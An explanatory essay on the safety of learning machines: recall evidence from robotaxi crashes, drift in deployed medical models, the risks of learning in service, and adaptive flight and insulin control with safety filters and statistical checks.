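
People cross roads away from crossings every day, and testers could easily have reproduced the main features of this situation with a dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed track. Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through revised software and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

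### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise explained in its recall filing that the software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is often sensible after a minor side impact, but here the car should have stayed where it was. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the woman's legs were in view of a side camera throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not track her.

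This accident would have been much harder to anticipate than the one in Tempe. A scenario catalogue might not include a person whom one vehicle throws under another, even though pedestrians, collisions with other cars and pulling over are each familiar. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering one. Engineers could still have found the fault more directly by asking what the car would do if an object were trapped underneath it, however it got there.

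### Four kinds of failure

The table sorts these incidents by what seems to have gone wrong. It also includes a second recall that Waymo filed in November 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that in that case, a car obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed.

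| Incident | Main kind of failure | A test that could have contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Foreseeable situation, tested too little | A closed ramp with signs but no barrier |
| Bay Area cones, May 2026 | Wrong priority, perhaps with poor recognition | Cones beside a second hazard |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Repair that did not generalise | Closures unlike those that prompted the repair |
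| School buses, autumn 2025 | Wrong priority, after a regression | A long stop with other priority vehicles nearby |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Wrong priority | Deep water on a fast road |
| Police directions, 2026 | New combination of known elements | An officer who disappears behind a vehicle |
| Uber, 2018 | Foreseeable situation, tested too little | A person crossing away from a crossing |
| Cruise, 2023 | New combination of known elements | A person trapped under the car |

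Some of these labels are judgements. For example, Waymo has not published how many ramp closures it tested, so "too little" is an inference from the result. The Austin incident of January 2026 does not fit the table, because the car stopped as it should have and a person gave it the wrong answer.

Foreseeable situations can still be rare enough for ordinary test driving to miss. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo was driving in March, its fleet would have covered about 23 million miles between 1 October and 9 November. Eleven incidents over that distance is about one per 2 million miles on all roads, so a test fleet would need to drive about 6 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A crew on a closed track could set out cones and closure signs in an afternoon, but covering enough different layouts would be harder because road crews arrange closures in many ways. Gates,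 chains and telephone poles are even more familiar, and Waymo had already issued recalls over low-speed collisions with them, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026).

Wrong priorities are harder to test for because they involve at least two hazards. A catalogue of 50 hazards contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. For each pair, someone also has to decide what the car should do, and the answer may depend on the speed of the road or the distance to the next vehicle. A car can pass every test that presents one hazard at a time without showing which of two hazards it would avoid when it cannot avoid both.

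The number of new combinations to test also grows explosively. A directed search might find some of them, but many traffic simulators stop a run at the first collision, so they could not have shown what Cruise's car did after its collision.

A repair needs to be tested on closures that the engineers did not use to design it. If they adjust the software until it avoids all 13 closures from April and May, success on those 13 is weak evidence of how it will handle the next one, just as a network's score on its training images is weak evidence of how it will do on new images. If the repaired car also passed tests on 13 new closures, chosen at random from those it would meet in service, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would still be about 21% per closure. Showing with the same confidence that it fails at fewer than one closure in a hundred would take about 300 such tests without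 a failure.

Waymo's freeway repair may have been worse than engineers thought, or it may have worked on most closures but failed on unusual ones in the autumn. A later software release could also have weakened it, as the August 2025 release weakened the handling of school buses. More varied tests would help in the first two cases. In the third, engineers would need to repeat the old tests on every new version.

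### What recall filings leave out

You can rarely tell from a filing whether a learned component was at fault. The form has a space for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it blank for the school buses, the flood and the construction zones. It came closest to explaining the school bus defect, which it blamed on a change in how the software predicted what other road users would do. Developers often train neural networks for that task, but Waymo did not say whether it used one here.

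Several of the documented errors could have occurred in conventional software. Uber's engineers chose to delay emergency braking by a second, and a rule for pulling over after a side impact requires no training data. These cases are therefore better evidence about testing complex machines than about neural networks in particular. Training may still have contributed, for instance by making the classifications in Tempe less stable, but the reports do not separate its effects from those of the surrounding design.

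The number of known incidents also depends on who records them. Austin's school district could count Waymo's violations because its buses carry cameras that record every vehicle that passes illegally. Few other mistakes are recorded so reliably by anyone outside the company. A robotaxi that enters an empty construction zone at night may leave no evidence except its own recordings, and the company then decides whether the event was serious enough to report. Companies do not always report fully, and Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had submitted a false report to federal investigators, which omitted that its car had dragged the pedestrian.

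Incident lists contain only the faults that testing missed. The public might learn of ten dangerous faults whether developers had caught 990 others before release or none at all. To measure how well pre-release testing works, regulators would need developers' records of the faults they caught as well as the recalls for those they missed.

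## What is lost when learning after deployment is forbidden?

After finding the first known case of the school bus fault, Waymo took eight weeks to repair every affected car. Until then, any unrepaired car could repeat a mistake Waymo already knew about. Such delays are one disadvantage of forbidding a machine to learn after deployment. Another is that the machine cannot adapt to changes in the world since its training, to its own wear or damage, or to users who differ from the average.

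Learning after deployment would not necessarily have shortened the delay. A car that passes a bus without hitting anyone receives no signal that it made a mistake, so it cannot learn from the mistake until someone provides one.

### A sepsis alarm in a pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many American hospitals use a program called the Epic Sepsis Model to spot it early. The University of Michigan Hospital switched the program off in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that Covid-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the program was raising false alarms. The paper also lists less dramatic changes that can mislead a medical model, such as new scanners, new diagnostic codes and payment rules that affect which diagnoses doctors record.

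Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the sepsis model's alerts in four health systems. The model flagged 9% of patients each day three weeks before the first Covid-19 case and 21% three weeks after. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients by then, but alerts still rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day.

Wong and colleagues did not measure how many of these alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The figures are better evidence that nurses' workload grew than that the model became less accurate.

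Learning in service might not have adapted the program in time. Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission. In a similar sepsis system that Kopanitsa studied in *Validation is not enough* (2026), confirmed diagnoses took 3 to 14 days to arrive. A learning system would have had at most a few weeks of confirmed cases, many involving a disease that doctors were still learning to recognise, whereas the hospital could switch the alerts off immediately.

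### How quickly do frozen systems age?

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four common types of model on 32 data sets. They simulated 20,000 releases for each of the 128 combinations. In each simulation, they trained a model on the year of data before a random date, then measured how much its error had grown by a random later date. They found degradation in 91% of the combinations.

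The 91% figure covers everything from barely noticeable decline to sudden collapse. On one data set, a neural network stayed accurate for a year before its errors rose steeply, while a simple linear model remained accurate throughout. The data sets are also a narrow sample. Fifteen concern flight delays, 11 concern share prices, and the others cover patient delays and the weather in Basel. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading the 91% as the share of medical tools that will degrade.

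Kopanitsa's study is closer to the question because it followed four systems that doctors were using. All four belonged to one large healthcare organisation, and nobody changed their parameters or alarm thresholds during the 18 to 24 months of observation. The table compares their results before release with those from the seventh month of use onwards. The ranking score is the chance that a system gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A calibration slope of 1 means predicted risks are spread as widely as real ones, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

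| System | Ranking score before | Ranking score after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Adverse outcomes predicted from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

With a slope of 0.71, if the system estimates one patient's odds of deteriorating at four times another's, the real ratio is about 2.7. The system can still rank patients fairly well, but a fixed alarm threshold will flag the wrong number of them.

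The decline in calibration was associated with missing and late inputs, such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results, and only weakly with changes in patient demographics. An observational study of four systems cannot prove that the missing inputs caused the decline. If they did, the hospital should first try to deliver the data on time, because a system that learned from the incomplete data would merely adjust to a fault in the hospital's records.

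A second deployed system, Google's mammogram reader, needed only a new threshold. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran it at two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had used images from around 2016 to set its threshold for recalling women. In the first weeks it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. It still ranked images equally well, scoring 0.98 in both periods.

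Kelly and colleagues then raised the thresholds without retraining the network. Recall rates fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second, against 4.7% for the human readers. Only the first service met their target of staying within two percentage points of the human rate. Newer scanners probably contributed to the problem. In the older images, the network recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor.

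The performance of other systems has barely declined over time. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (2026) tested a program that finds cases of self-harm in emergency department notes. It found 79% of cases in the 2012–2017 notes used to develop it and 76% in notes from 2018–2021, and its other scores hardly changed. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) reports that a model for predicting severe tooth loss, trained on survey data from 2016, had a ranking score of 0.864 that year and 0.850 in 2024. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) reports larger drift. For every 100 intensive-care patients from 2017–2019, 11 of whom had sepsis, a sepsis model from 2008–2010 missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms.

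It is hard to predict which changes will matter. Finlayson and colleagues cite more sensitive tests for troponin, a sign of heart damage, as an example of a change that can mislead a model. But the monitoring method in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) found no shift in the data when two hospitals adopted such a test in 2015. It did find shifts at another hospital, where doctors had changed how often they ordered two other blood tests. A shift in the data can also be harmless. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a new laboratory kit that gradually changed one of the 48 inputs to a model predicting hospital admissions. This apparently had little effect on the predictions, because the model gave that input little weight.

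Comparable figures for driving software are hard to find. Waymo, for example, replaces its software too often for any one version to stay in use for two years.

### Wear, damage and unusual users

Drift affects a whole fleet or hospital, but some changes affect only one machine. Suppose a minor bump turns a car's camera by one degree. A pedestrian 50 metres ahead then appears 87 centimetres to one side of their real position. A fleet-wide update cannot correct this, because the other cameras still point straight ahead.

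Users vary in the same way. An insulin pump might be designed for patients whose blood sugar falls by 2 millimoles per litre for each unit of insulin. To bring a patient from 9 down to 5, it gives two units. If a patient's blood sugar instead falls by 3 per unit, the same two units will bring it down to 3, which is dangerously low. A pump designed correctly for the average patient can therefore give this patient too much insulin every day.

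### What can go wrong when a machine learns in service?

A machine that learns can forget. Suppose a car estimates how well its tyres grip the road and corrects the estimate after every stop:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.01 × (measured grip − old estimate)

Each stop reduces the weight of everything earlier by 1%. After 300 stops on dry summer roads, the stops made before summer retain 0.99^300, or about 5%, of their weight. The car has almost entirely lost what it learned about wet roads, so its estimate will be too high in the first autumn rain.

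Neural networks can lose skills for a related reason. Many skills share the same parameters, so training on new examples can undo what the network learned from earlier ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have shown it in experiments, such as the 2013 study by Goodfellow and colleagues that Vela and colleagues cite. Vela and colleagues found a similar weakness when they trained a network on three months of weather instead of a year. Its errors varied more with the seasons and reached higher peaks.

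A developer can detect forgetting by testing each new version on old cases. A machine that learns in service would have to store those cases and test itself on them after each change. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate adaptive medical devices on what they retain as well as what they learn.

A machine can also distort its own training data. For example, 100 patients might have symptoms that would lead to sepsis in 80 of them without treatment. The system raises the alarm for all 100, doctors treat them early, and only 20 develop sepsis. If the system learns from these records, it will lower its estimate of the risk from 80% to 20% and may stop raising the alarm. The next 100 patients with these symptoms would then miss the early treatment that had kept the sepsis rate low.

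Finlayson and colleagues report that radiologists who relied too heavily on computer-aided mammography became worse at finding cancer. A system that then learned from those radiologists' readings would complete a feedback loop by treating the cancers they missed as healthy tissue. This second step is an inference, because the documented case did not involve a system that learned after deployment.

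Fast results can be misleading even without a feedback loop. In the older images that Kelly and colleagues used, screening had initially found only 876 of the 2,001 cancers. The other 1,125 were found later, some only at the next screening three years afterwards. Google's system had flagged about a quarter of these, or roughly 280. If it had learned from the immediate results, it would have counted those early detections as mistakes.

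Attackers can exploit learning by supplying bad data, which is called poisoning. The best-known public case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day of its release in March 2016 after users coordinated to make it post abusive messages. Tay was not safety-critical, and some of its worst posts repeated what users had told it to say. The evidence on poisoning in machines that can injure people comes from experiments. Version updates that use data from the fleet are also vulnerable, but the developer can inspect the data and test the new version before installing it.

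Finally, machines that learn separately diverge. Hatherley and Sparrow, in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, treat this variation between copies, like variation over time, as an ethical problem. Field evidence is scarce because, as *AEGIS* (2026) explains, manufacturers generally lock the AI in medical devices once they have authorisation. In a mild example from Kelly and colleagues' study, each screening service had its own threshold, so the same mammogram could lead to a recall at one service and not at the other.

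### How often should a developer update?

More frequent updates could lower a frozen system's average failure rate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the failure rate rises each month by 5% of its starting value, and each update returns it to that value. With yearly updates, the rate climbs to 60% above its starting value before each update and averages 30% above it. With quarterly updates, it climbs to 15% above and averages 7.5% above.

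Now suppose that each update has a 10% chance of introducing a regression. The regression adds failures at twice the starting rate, and engineers take a month to find and remove it. On average, an update then costs as much as a 20% excess lasting one month (0.1 × 200%). Spread over the T months between updates, the total is

average excess in per cent = 2.5T + 20/T

| Updates | Excess from drift | Excess from regressions | Total |
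|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 30% | 1.7% | 31.7% |
| Half-yearly | 15% | 3.3% | 18.3% |
| Quarterly | 7.5% | 6.7% | 14.2% |
| Monthly | 2.5% | 20% | 22.5% |
| Weekly | 0.6% | 86.7% | 87.2% |

The total is lowest when updates are √(20/2.5), or about 2.8, months apart. Updating more often than that adds more failures than it removes. If better testing cut the chance of a regression from 10% to 2.5%, the best interval would halve to 1.4 months and the average excess would halve to about 7%. Testing also takes time, and the FAA notes that the need to assure each version limits how often developers can update.

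The result depends on how long a regression lasts. If the next update always removed it, regressions would add 20% at any update interval, and faster updating would always help. Faster updating would also always help if smaller updates carried proportionally smaller risks. Learning in service consists of many tiny updates, so the case for it depends partly on showing that the risk of each one is correspondingly small.

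Real drift may not be steady either. For the network that stayed accurate for a year and then collapsed, quarterly updates would have made little difference at first and then become essential. A developer who monitors the error can update the network when the error starts to rise, instead of on a fixed schedule.

### Should regulators lock medical algorithms?

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) describe the "update problem": whether a regulator should approve only the version of an algorithm it has examined, or also allow the algorithm to adapt after approval. They argue that this distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms misses the main risks. One is concept drift, in which the same inputs come to mean something different, as fever did when COVID-19 spread in 2020. Another is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes,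 for example because a hospital starts treating older patients. They also point to unstable models, which can treat similar patients differently.

Locking an algorithm does not prevent concept drift or covariate shift, and it preserves any instability the model already has. Babic and colleagues therefore want regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and less on plans that manufacturers write in advance for future changes. INSEAD, the business school where two of them worked, adds that AI systems might eventually monitor one another.

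Later evidence supports their diagnosis. Kopanitsa's four systems and Google's mammogram reader all behaved differently in use, although nobody had changed their parameters.

The best reply accepts that the problem is real but argues that monitoring is not good enough to replace the ban on learning after deployment. Kelly and colleagues estimate that checking a system's sensitivity to within five percentage points in one group of women takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening. The two screening services in their trial found 73 in all in about two months. At that rate, they would need about seven years to find 150 in a group that makes up 5% of the women screened, and an adaptive system could have changed many times by then.

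Statistical checks on each update have a similar weakness. Feng points out in *Learning to Safely Approve Updates to Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) that the proposed tests control the rate of wrongly approved updates only if the data are stationary, meaning their statistical properties stay the same over time. But developers want adaptive algorithms precisely because those properties change.

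There is also no well-functioning monitoring system to take over. *AEGIS* notes that gradual degradation does not count as a reportable event in the US Food and Drug Administration's database of harm from medical devices. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) found in interviews that drift was a commonly reported problem and that responsibility for monitoring was often unclear. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic and other colleagues themselves call for the reporting system to be reformed or replaced.

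Locking a device also makes the cause of a problem easier to find. If a locked device gets worse, something around it must have changed, whereas an adaptive device may have changed itself. Poor version records already cause this confusion. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) compared the performance of a program that finds blood clots in the lungs with the results its manufacturer had given the FDA. The researchers could not confirm that hospitals were using the version the FDA had cleared, so an update may explain part of the difference in performance.

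Weak monitoring is dangerous for locked devices too, because their performance can decline for years before anyone notices. Babic and colleagues are right that locking a device without monitoring it offers false reassurance. But a locked device gets worse only as fast as its surroundings change, while an adaptive one can also go wrong through its own learning. Until monitoring improves, the safer policy is to lock each version, monitor it and replace it when its performance declines.

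### Which losses can version updates recover?

Version updates work best for changes that many machines share, such as a new scanner or a type of road closure that the whole fleet misreads. Such an update may not require retraining. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), a detector of attacks on industrial equipment became much less accurate after 2015, but resetting its thresholds with data from 2017 kept it usable for longer. A retrained version may not last either, as one trained on the 2017 data failed on data from 2019.

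Some systems rarely need updates. A model for classifying satellite images in *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) remained acceptable for about five years on average. If a shared change is too sudden for an update, the operator can switch the system off, as Michigan did with its sepsis alerts, or restrict its operating domain, as Waymo did with freeways.

Slow changes in a single machine rarely require it to learn in service. A mechanic can measure a camera's angle at each inspection and correct one stored number. A doctor can likewise adjust an insulin pump to a patient at each appointment, if the patient's response stays fairly stable between appointments.

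That leaves changes that are specific to one machine or user and too fast for an inspection or update. A drone that loses part of a propeller has seconds to adapt, and a patient's response to insulin can change within a day. Even then, a frozen controller with a memory may cope if its training included enough kinds of damage, as LocoFormer did with a failed motor. Learning after deployment is most valuable when the damage is unlike anything in the training.

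Machines that need to adapt quickly can often measure their own errors. Many times a second, a drone can compare the turn its controller commanded with the turn it made, and an insulin pump with a glucose sensor can measure the effect of a dose within hours. It may take three years to establish whether a cancer detector was right, so it would gain much less from learning in service.

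## Can a machine learn in service within limits proved beforehand?

In 1956 the US Air Force studied aircraft controllers that adjust themselves in flight. It later tested the idea on the X-15, a rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three X-15s had a self-adjusting controller, and it crashed in 1967. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a craft with adaptive flight control.

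### How the X-15 set its own gain

Movable surfaces on the tail steer an aircraft by pushing against the air. A small movement has a large effect at high speed in thick air and almost none at the edge of space. The X-15 went between these conditions within minutes. A controller compares the rotation the pilot asked for with the rotation the aircraft achieves, multiplies the difference by a number called the gain, and moves the surfaces accordingly. A gain that suits thin air is far too high for thick air, and makes the aircraft overshoot, overcorrect and start to oscillate.

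The MH-96, built by Honeywell, found its own gain. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, and lowered it if the oscillation passed a preset size. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a 2008 conference paper, write the signal that drove these changes as

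y = |Gδ| − k

Here δ is the controller's output, G is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which instability would appear, and k is the permitted amount of oscillation. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative. The designers did not need an accurate model of the aircraft's aerodynamics.

The aircraft flew 65 times with this controller and reached 354,200 feet (108 km). NASA considered this controller better for flights out of the atmosphere than the fixed-gain controllers in the other two X-15s, because it damped the aircraft's swaying early in re-entry, before the air became thick.

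NASA's engineers knew the rule had a weakness. The rule raised the gain when it detected no oscillation, but slack in the mechanical controls could hide a small oscillation. The gain then drifted above the safe value until a larger disturbance took up the slack. The tail surfaces also controlled both pitch and roll, and could not move faster than 26 degrees per second. On two flights, pitch control used up all the available movement and the pilot briefly lost control of roll. Large signals masked the oscillation that should have lowered the gain, so the gain rose further.

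### The flight of 15 November 1967

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct Michael Adams's last flight to the second. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The same equipment had flown without trouble at lower altitudes, and NASA (2015) reports that its designers had assumed it would be safe everywhere. Adams was working through a full schedule of experiments while the nose drifted to the right. He probably also misread an instrument that had two display modes. Ground controllers kept telling him the flight looked good until he reported a spin.

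Adams came out of the spin after three turns, upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but they don't blame the controller for the whole accident. The accident began with the arcing, and the ground team could very likely have saved the flight by ending the mission when the first malfunctions appeared. Adams was also supposed to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control of the small steering rockets. He apparently forgot, and switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation.

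Dydek and colleagues focus on the controller. Their 2008 simulation replaced the electrical fault with an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. It reproduced the drift, the spin and the final oscillation, but not Adams's recovery from the spin. They argue that the sudden change took the aircraft outside the conditions the controller had been designed for, and that adjusting the gain was not enough to bring it back. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) examines how the controller and the aircraft's dynamics might together have caused the crash, and describes a modern adaptive controller designed around a stability proof.

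The 2008 version of the modern controller survived the simulated fault, and its designers concluded that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller. One simulated fault is not enough to support that conclusion. Their proof also addresses the limit on how far a control surface can move, but in the real oscillation the surface reached the limit on how fast it could move.

Engineers could have predicted the oscillation with describing function analysis, a pencil-and-paper method available at the time. Jeb Orr, who worked on NASA's later review of the accident, told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it.

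### Neural networks on a damaged F-15

In 2006, NASA flew an F-15 whose controller contained neural networks that learned in flight. The aim was to help pilots control a damaged aircraft without telling the system what had broken. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe two kinds of simulated damage in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. One made the aircraft less stable by altering how its canards (small wings near the nose) responded. The other froze one of the two stabilators, the tail surfaces that control pitch and help with roll.

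The networks added a correction to the ordinary controller's commands. Their weights changed in proportion to the error between the intended and actual motion, and a further term held back their growth. Engineers also capped the weights and made the networks ignore errors no larger than those of a healthy aircraft.

With the canard fault, learning mostly helped. One pilot's ratings for formation flying returned to those of the undamaged aircraft, while the other found pitch control better but sideways control worse in a harder tracking task. With the frozen stabilator, Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the average rating for precise formation flying worsened from 4 without learning to 5 with it, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst. One pilot's rating went from 4 to 7. Learning had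 made the aircraft prone to oscillations in which the pilot's corrections were out of step with its motion.

After engineers revised the networks, the pilots' average rating improved to 3, and in one standard manoeuvre the largest roll error fell from about 14 degrees per second without learning to 7 with it. With so few pilots and flights, the ratings alone are weak evidence of improvement, though the measured errors support them.

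### How a correct proof can miss an oscillation

The first F-15 networks came with a mathematical proof that the weights and the tracking error would stay within bounds. A much simpler learning controller shows how such a proof works and what can defeat it. Let x be the error in the aircraft's roll rate. Left alone, the error grows at an unknown rate a, and the controller pushes back with a gain k that it learns:

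dx/dt = ax − kx
dk/dt = γx²

The constant γ sets the speed of learning. As long as any error remains, the gain rises. To prove that this works, we define a quantity that combines the error with the distance between the gain and a sufficient value, a + 1:

V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/(2γ)

Substituting the first two equations gives

dV/dt = (a − k)x² + (k − a − 1)x² = −x²

*V* can never be negative, and it falls whenever there is an error. So the error must die away and the gain must settle at a finite value, however unstable the aircraft is. This proof covers every value of *a*, which no amount of testing could do.

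Now suppose that each correction takes effect 0.05 seconds late, about the delay in the F-15's learning system. Even an aircraft with a = 0 then becomes unstable if the gain multiplied by the delay exceeds π/2, which happens at a gain of about 31. The learning rule does not keep the gain below this limit. If γ is 10 and sensor noise keeps the measured error around 0.1, the gain rises by about 0.1 per second and crosses the limit in a little over five minutes. The aircraft then oscillates, which produces larger errors that raise the gain even faster.

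Burken and colleagues found a similar cycle on the F-15. Delays produced errors that the networks could not remove, so one weight kept growing until it caused oscillations, which made the weight grow faster. The engineers removed the input most responsible, slowed learning during aggressive manoeuvres and made unused weights decay.

The equations also leave out the pilot, who learns too. In his summary of the tests, Bosworth noted an "interesting interaction between pilot adaptation and system adaptation". Two learners that respond to each other's corrections can produce an oscillation that neither would produce alone.

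### Limiting what can change

The simplest remedy is to restrict the gain to a fixed range, as in the earlier example of a speed controller. Suppose k must stay between 1 and 10 for the aircraft above, again with a = 0. The gain multiplied by the delay then never exceeds 0.5. The error dies away if this product stays below 1.5, even when the gain keeps changing, so the aircraft is stable however the learning rule moves k within its range. The engineers do have to know the longest possible delay.

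The limit also restricts how much damage learning can compensate for. If damage raises a to 12, the aircraft needs a gain above 12 to stay under control. A gain of 18 would work even with the delay, but the limit doesn't allow it.

NASA took a cautious version of this approach with its heavy rocket, the Space Launch System. A conventional controller with gains fixed in advance provides most of the control, and the adaptive part adjusts only the overall gain. It raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and lowers it when it detects unwanted oscillation. The MH-96, by contrast, was designed to operate at the edge of instability. In 2013, NASA tested the rocket's controller on an F/A-18 that flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023) trace the controller's development up to the Artemis I mission in *Path to First Flight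 of Adaptive Augmenting Control*.

Neural-Fly (2022), a controller for drones in strong wind, combines a frozen network with a small amount of learning. It estimates the force of the wind as

F = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …

The φs are features that the frozen network computes, and only the coefficients a₁, a₂ and so on change in flight. The developer can therefore test the network once, and an investigator can reconstruct what the drone had learned from a short log of coefficients. Because the force depends linearly on the coefficients, engineers can also prove a limit on how far the drone strays from its path.

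That limit is above zero and depends on sensor noise, how quickly the wind changes and how much of the force the features cannot express. Suppose the features miss a steady force of 0.2 newtons and the controller pushes back with 4 newtons for each metre of displacement. The drone then settles 5 centimetres off course, and adjusting the coefficients cannot remove the error. If ice on a propeller produces forces unlike any in the training data, the features may miss a much larger force, and the limit would then be much larger too.

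### Filtering what the machine does

A safety filter restricts the learner's actions but not its learning. The usual design is called Simplex, after an architecture by the computer scientist Lui Sha. A complex controller runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simpler, verified controller before the machine leaves the region from which it can still be kept safe.

Consider a car that can brake at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.5 seconds. If the road ahead is clear for 30 metres, its speed v must satisfy

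0.5v + v²/12 ≤ 30

The first term is the distance covered during the delay and the second is the braking distance. The highest permitted speed is 16.2 m/s, or 58 km/h. At 20 m/s the car would need 43 metres to stop, so the filter blocks that speed if the learned controller proposes it. The filter applies the same limit whether the proposal came from a good network, a poisoned one or one that changed its parameters a minute ago.

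Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, prove a general version of this guarantee. Every action that the machine takes is safe if three assumptions hold:

- The check is sound, so it never passes an unsafe action.
- The machine starts in a state from which a safe action exists, and each such action leads to another state of the same kind.
- The safety software is operating within the conditions for which its designers verified it.

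The second assumption is the hardest to design for. The car must be clear of obstacles now and still able to stop before it reaches one, so the filter has to act at 30 metres rather than at 3.

The F-15 had its own filter because its learning software was experimental and ran on a single computer with no backup. The filter let the networks make small rapid corrections and large slow ones, but limited large rapid ones and switched the learning off if they persisted. According to Bosworth, the only safety disengagements in the tests came from very aggressive pilot inputs.

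### Testing each change before accepting it

When nobody can write down the safe region, a machine can still test each proposed change statistically. Seldonian algorithms split the data in two, using one part to find a promising change and the other to test whether it meets a safety requirement at a stated confidence level. If the change fails the test, the machine keeps its old behaviour.

Suppose a warehouse robot may make an emergency stop near a person on at most 1% of its trips. It generates a new way of driving, and the test data contain 6 such stops in 1,200 trips. The rate is 0.5%, and the 95% upper bound is just under 1%, so the robot adopts the change. With 6 stops in 1,000 trips, the bound would be about 1.2%, and the robot would reject the change.

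This guarantee covers one decision at a time. If the robot proposes an unsafe change every week, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes within a year is 93%. To keep the chance for the whole year at 5%, each unsafe change must have only about a 0.1% chance of passing. At the same rate of stops, each weekly test then needs about 3,600 trips instead of 1,200. The guarantee also assumes that the test trips resemble later ones, which stops being true when conditions drift.

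The robot also needs test data, but collecting it by trying the new behaviour on people would expose them to the risk that the test is meant to exclude. If the old behaviour includes some randomness, the robot can instead reweight data from its past trips, as in importance sampling, to estimate how the new behaviour would have done. This works only for actions that the old behaviour sometimes took.

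Safe Bayesian optimisation deals with the same problem by moving in small steps from a setting already known to be safe. Suppose a robot arm may overshoot its target by at most 5 centimetres, and engineers are confident the overshoot changes by no more than 2 centimetres for each unit of gain. At a gain of 4 the arm overshoots by 2 centimetres, so every gain up to 5.5 must be safe. The arm then runs at a gain of 5 and overshoots by 2.5 centimetres, which extends the safe range to 6.25. In practice, a statistical model usually determines how far each measurement can extend the safe range.

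The proof depends on the assumed smoothness. An arm that begins to resonate at a gain of 5.4 could go from a small overshoot to a violent one when the gain changes by less than a tenth of a unit, and nobody could predict this from the measurements at 4 and 5. The X-15 and the F-15 had thresholds of this kind.

### Insulin pumps that adapt to their users

The iLet, an approved insulin pump, adapts to its wearer during use. It starts with only the wearer's body weight, then adjusts its doses according to readings from a glucose sensor. Insulin dosing is a clear example of why a learning machine may need a limit on what it does as well as on what it learns.

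A simplified insulin pump might estimate how far one unit of insulin lowers its user's blood sugar. After every dose, it would move its estimate a fifth of the way towards the fall it measured. If the estimate started at 2 millimoles per litre and the true figure were 3, the estimate would reach about 2.9 after ten doses.

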